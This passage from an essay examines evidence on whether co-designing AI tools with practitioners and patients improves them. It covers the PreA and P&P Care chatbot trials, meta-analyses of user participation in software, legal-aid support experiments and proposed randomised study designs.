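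Fine-tuning made the chatbot much worse. Its score fell from 4.56 to 3.86 for taking a history, from 4.67 to 2.47 for diagnosis and from 4.23 to 2.21 for ordering tests. The fine-tuned version gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases and failed to suggest necessary tests in 39%. It also picked up the doctors' unfriendly tone.

Tao and colleagues conclude that co-design is a more effective strategy than passively collecting local data. The experiment doesn't support this, because both versions were co-designed. A proper comparison of the two strategies needs four versions, and the team tested two. These are the diagnosis scores:

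| | Without local recordings | Tuned on local recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | Not tested | Not tested |
| Co-designed instructions | 4.67 | 2.47 |

The experiment compared only the two columns, so it did not measure the effect of co-design, which is the difference between the two rows. GPT-4o mini with a page of sensible instructions written by one doctor might have scored 3.5 or 4.6 on the same patients. If it had scored 4.6, involving more than 200 co-designers would have improved the diagnosis score by less than a tenth of a point.

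The experiment does show that recordings of rushed consultations can be bad training data. Tao and colleagues explain that when the recordings conflicted with the co-designed instructions, the model tended to follow the recordings. A doctor with three minutes for each patient may examine someone without describing the examination, or write down a diagnosis without saying it aloud, and a model trained on the conversation learns to leave these steps out. These omissions explain only part of the damage, because even if every missing diagnosis scored the minimum of 1, the remaining cases averaged only about 3.1.

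Selecting the data first might have avoided some of the harm, as it did with the edits to discharge summaries, but Tao and colleagues did not try training on only good consultations. Basu therefore takes the result as evidence against training on raw local recordings, but not against training on data in general, and calls the case for co-design "hypothesis-generating".

The grading may also have favoured the untuned version. The graders came from the panel that had guided PreA's development, and they used a scale developed during the co-design process. Any such bias is unlikely to explain a gap of more than two points, but it would matter if the gap were smaller.

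### A trial in which both groups had the same chatbot

The other trial tested P&P Care, a chatbot that gives health advice to people in villages and towns. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) began the design with 12 patients, eight carers and 16 community health workers. The researchers swapped roles with these co-designers, playing patients who struggled to read while patients and health workers acted as researchers and defined what a good consultation should look like.

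Older co-designers often didn't know how to start a conversation with a chatbot, so the team made training videos of 30 seconds or less and tested them in the trial. All 2,113 participants used P&P Care, and about half watched the videos first. No group received ordinary care, partly because doctors were scarce and reluctant to have their consultations recorded.

Graders read the conversations and scored how well each person understood their own health needs. The average was 2.95 with the videos and 2.34 without, a standardised difference of 0.54, or about half the typical spread between individuals. Participants' own ratings hardly differed, so questionnaires alone would have missed most of the effect. Participants rated the chatbot's usefulness at 4.21 with the videos and 4.09 without, a standardised difference of 0.14, and their ratings of their own understanding showed no significant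 difference.

This is good evidence for the videos, but not for co-designing them, because nobody tested videos made without the co-designers, and both groups used the same co-designed chatbot. *Building a primary care chatbot with people, not for them*, a post about the project, still reports that "our co-designed system significantly improved health awareness".

A pilot test before the trial better illustrates how going to users can improve reliability. In the mountains of Sichuan and Chongqing, the connection failed so often that only four in ten consultations reached the end. Engineers made the chatbot store data on the phone, wait longer for replies and send less over the network. In the trial, only 31 of 2,202 people dropped out because of network failures. The team would probably have missed this fault in Beijing, where the first workshops took place. But any team that tests in a mountain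 village could find it, whether or not it lets the villagers share in decisions.

### What research on older software found

Jun He and William King (2008), in *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, combined 82 studies of user participation in ordinary business software and judged participation "minimally-to-moderately beneficial". Participation affected users' attitudes and behaviour more than productivity. They suspect that much of the effect on attitudes arose because academics and consultants had promoted participation for years.

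Most of this research reports correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0.3 between participation and satisfaction means that participation accounts for 9% of the variation in satisfaction (0.3²). *The effect of user engagement on system success* (Hwang and Thorn, 1999) combined 25 studies and found that participation had moderate correlations with a system's quality, its use and users' satisfaction, but a minimal correlation with the system's effect on individual users. Involvement in a narrower, psychological sense, meaning how much the system matters to the user, was generally more strongly correlated with success than participation was.

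Abelein, Sharp and Paech (2013) sound more confident in *Does Involving Users in Software Development Really Influence System Success?*, which concludes that participation and involvement make systems more successful. They collected 133 correlations from 86 studies and found that 92% were positive, but they counted only statistically significant correlations. In a study of 100 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be significant, so a correlation of 0.1 would be left out. The 92% suggests that participation helps more often than it hurts, but it doesn't show how often participation makes no detectable difference. Results for keeping projects on time and within budget ranged from −0.47 to 0.51.

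A correlation also doesn't show that participation caused the success. A well-run project with a generous budget can afford to invite users and is also more likely to produce good software. People who like the finished system may remember influencing it more than they did.

Satisfaction is also much easier to measure than use or quality. Of the studies Abelein and colleagues reviewed, 50 measured satisfaction, 18 measured use and 17 measured system quality. The AI cases show that satisfaction can be misleading. Clinicians in Nairobi praised AI Consult in a survey, but Agweyu and colleagues later found that they seldom followed its red alerts in full. Defenders who had wanted software for predicting sentences hardly used it.

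Accuracy doesn't guarantee use either. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a chatbot that helps caseworkers with the rules for American benefit programmes. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 40% on average, but they tended to use it less over time.

He and King conclude from their results that participation should make users feel that the system is theirs if the aim is acceptance, and give developers the knowledge of the work that they lack if the aim is productivity. A project can easily do one without the other. A workshop may leave fifty people enthusiastic without teaching the developers anything new, and an experienced defender can correct a basic misunderstanding in an hour without making her colleagues any keener to use the tool.

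### Extra help for legal-aid staff

Organisations can also encourage adoption after a tool is built by helping people use it. For *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (2025), Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim gave 91 people paid AI tools for up to two months. Some, chosen at random, also received "concierge" support, with office hours, assistance and examples of how colleagues used the tools.

Law360's *Study Sees Promise For Gen AI Tools In Closing Justice Gap* reports that 88% of participants with support said the tools had a positive effect, compared with 62% of those without it. If the two groups were about the same size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9 to 43 points. Across both groups, 90% said they were more productive and 75% intended to keep using the tools.

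These are self-reports, and people who have had weeks of friendly help may feel they should say it worked. But Chien and Kim assigned the support at random, so their study is better evidence for support than any trial described here is for co-design. Before the trial, women were much less likely than men to use or value the tools, and by the end women's and men's results were indistinguishable. A weekly drop-in session might therefore get more staff to use a tool than a design workshop would.

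But support can't correct a tool that does the wrong job. Chien and Kim think tools directed by legal-aid lawyers may have the greatest potential to extend services to more people, but they did not test one.

### Objections to involving practitioners

Critics argue that participation can be unpaid labour, as it was for the government defenders Princeton interviewed. Basu reports that PreA is protected intellectual property and that its developers are discussing commercial licences. A company could profit from a product that patients and nurses helped make safe.

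The obvious remedy is to pay practitioners for design work. Where the rules forbid payment, an office can count the work as part of the job and reduce a lawyer's caseload accordingly. This makes involvement more expensive because volunteers had been doing the work unpaid.

Involving practitioners can also make a tool look legitimate. A hospital manager who sees "co-designed" in the title of a successful trial may assume that co-design caused the success. A public agency may consult people about a tool it has already decided to buy. Builders can reduce this risk by publishing what participants asked for, what changed as a result, and what the builders refused to change and why. This would let outsiders judge how much influence participants had, though it would not give participants the power to stop a project.

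The people who volunteer may be unlike those who don't. How much this matters depends on what they are asked to do. To reveal a fault, it is enough for one participant to run into it. If a fault affects a share *p* of users, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen participants will meet it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 36 participants, there is a 98% chance that at least one will encounter a fault that affects one user in ten, and a 52% chance for a fault that affects one in 50. But if the fault occurs only in mountain villages and every participant lives in Beijing, the chance is zero. So a small group is adequate for finding common faults as long as it covers the different places and kinds of work. It is much less suitable for deciding how many false alarms are acceptable, because a few enthusiasts may tolerate far more interruptions than their colleagues. Developers should put that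 question to a larger random sample of staff.

Professionals may not represent their clients' interests, even when they mean to. PreA shortened doctors' consultations but took up more of patients' time. Basu worries that poor patients could eventually deal mainly with an algorithm while richer ones see a doctor. The PreA team did include patients, and involving them can change a tool's purpose. In the P&P Care workshops, eight of the 12 patients cared more about living with a long-term illness than about fixing one set of symptoms.

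Clients are harder to involve in public defence and child protection, where they may be in jail, in crisis or too young. Former clients and parents who have been through an investigation could take part instead. They would need to decide some things separately from the professionals, because a parent may hesitate to contradict a social worker in the same room. Developers should also directly measure how a tool affects clients, since no panel can foresee every effect.

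Practitioners can influence a tool that runs on a general model even when they cannot change the model's weights, though some critics doubt that their involvement can achieve much in such cases. Penda's clinicians influenced AI Consult without access to the weights, and PreA's co-designers shaped the tool through its instructions. Changing the weights does not always help, and Tao and colleagues made the chatbot worse when they did so.

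The objection is stronger when the model's owner replaces the model. Basu notes that the PreA results apply only to the version in the trial, so an office should run practitioners' test cases on each new version before switching to it. An office that needs to train a model itself can choose an open one, as Stammbach and colleagues did.

### A study that would isolate the effect

One experiment, *Effects of the User Participation Process and Task Meaningfulness on Key Information System Outcomes* (Hunton and Price, 1997), did vary participation itself. Hunton and Price randomly gave 144 data-entry clerks one of four levels of say over the design of a payroll screen, and reported that satisfaction and measured performance both rose with the clerks' influence. But Bentley University, where Hunton later worked, found him guilty of misconduct, and Retraction Watch counts 37 retractions of his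 papers. The design is worth copying, but his results are not reliable without an independent replication.

A funder could test whether involving practitioners improves an AI tool by giving 12 teams the same model, budget and deadline, and assigning them at random to two groups. Six teams would share design decisions with practitioners. The other six would spend the same money on other improvements, such as hiring a specialist consultant and doing more testing. Without this matched spending, the study would compare careful teams with careless ones. Another six teams could build the tool without practitioners and spend part of the budget on the kind of support Chien and Kim provided.

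Practitioners who had not worked with any of the teams would write the test cases and grade the results without knowing who had built which tool. The funder would then assign the tools to clinics or offices at random. Staff everywhere would get the same basic training and would not be told how their tool was designed. Computer logs would record use for at least six months, long enough to see whether it declines. Observers would check the work itself as well as the notes, and researchers would follow the patients or clients.

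The number of teams matters more than the number of cases. For a comparison of two groups of teams, the uncertainty in the difference between their error rates (its standard error) is

√[2(τ² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) / *k*]

where *k* is the number of teams in each group, *n* the number of cases graded for each tool, *p* the typical error rate, and τ the standard deviation of the true error rates of tools built in the same way. Suppose *p* is 25%, τ is 3 percentage points and graders check 2,000 cases per tool. With one team in each group, the standard error is 4.5 points. Checking ten times as many cases reduces it only to 4.3, because the cases can't show whether one team was simply better than the other. With six teams in each group, it falls to 1.8 points.

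A study of that size could reliably detect a difference of about six points. If co-design lowers the error rate by only one point, a study would need more than 300 teams to detect the effect, and no funder is likely to pay for one that large.

A cheaper study could use a single team. Suppose clinicians ask for 12 changes to a tool, and the developers come up with 12 of their own. Each of 40 clinics would get a version with a random half of the changes from each list. Comparing clinics with and without a particular change would show its effect, and comparing the lists would show whose ideas helped more. Differences between teams would not affect the results, because one team would build every version. However, this design could test only adjustments to an existing tool, not a change of purpose such as the New Jersey project's turn to search.

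Neither study would show whether helping to design a tool makes people more willing to use it. To test that, an office could ask for volunteers, randomly choose some of them for the design group, and later compare how often the chosen and unchosen volunteers use the same finished tool. Even a large effect would directly influence few people, because a design group of 20 in an office of 500 lawyers is only 4% of the users. The others will mostly judge the tool by how well it works.
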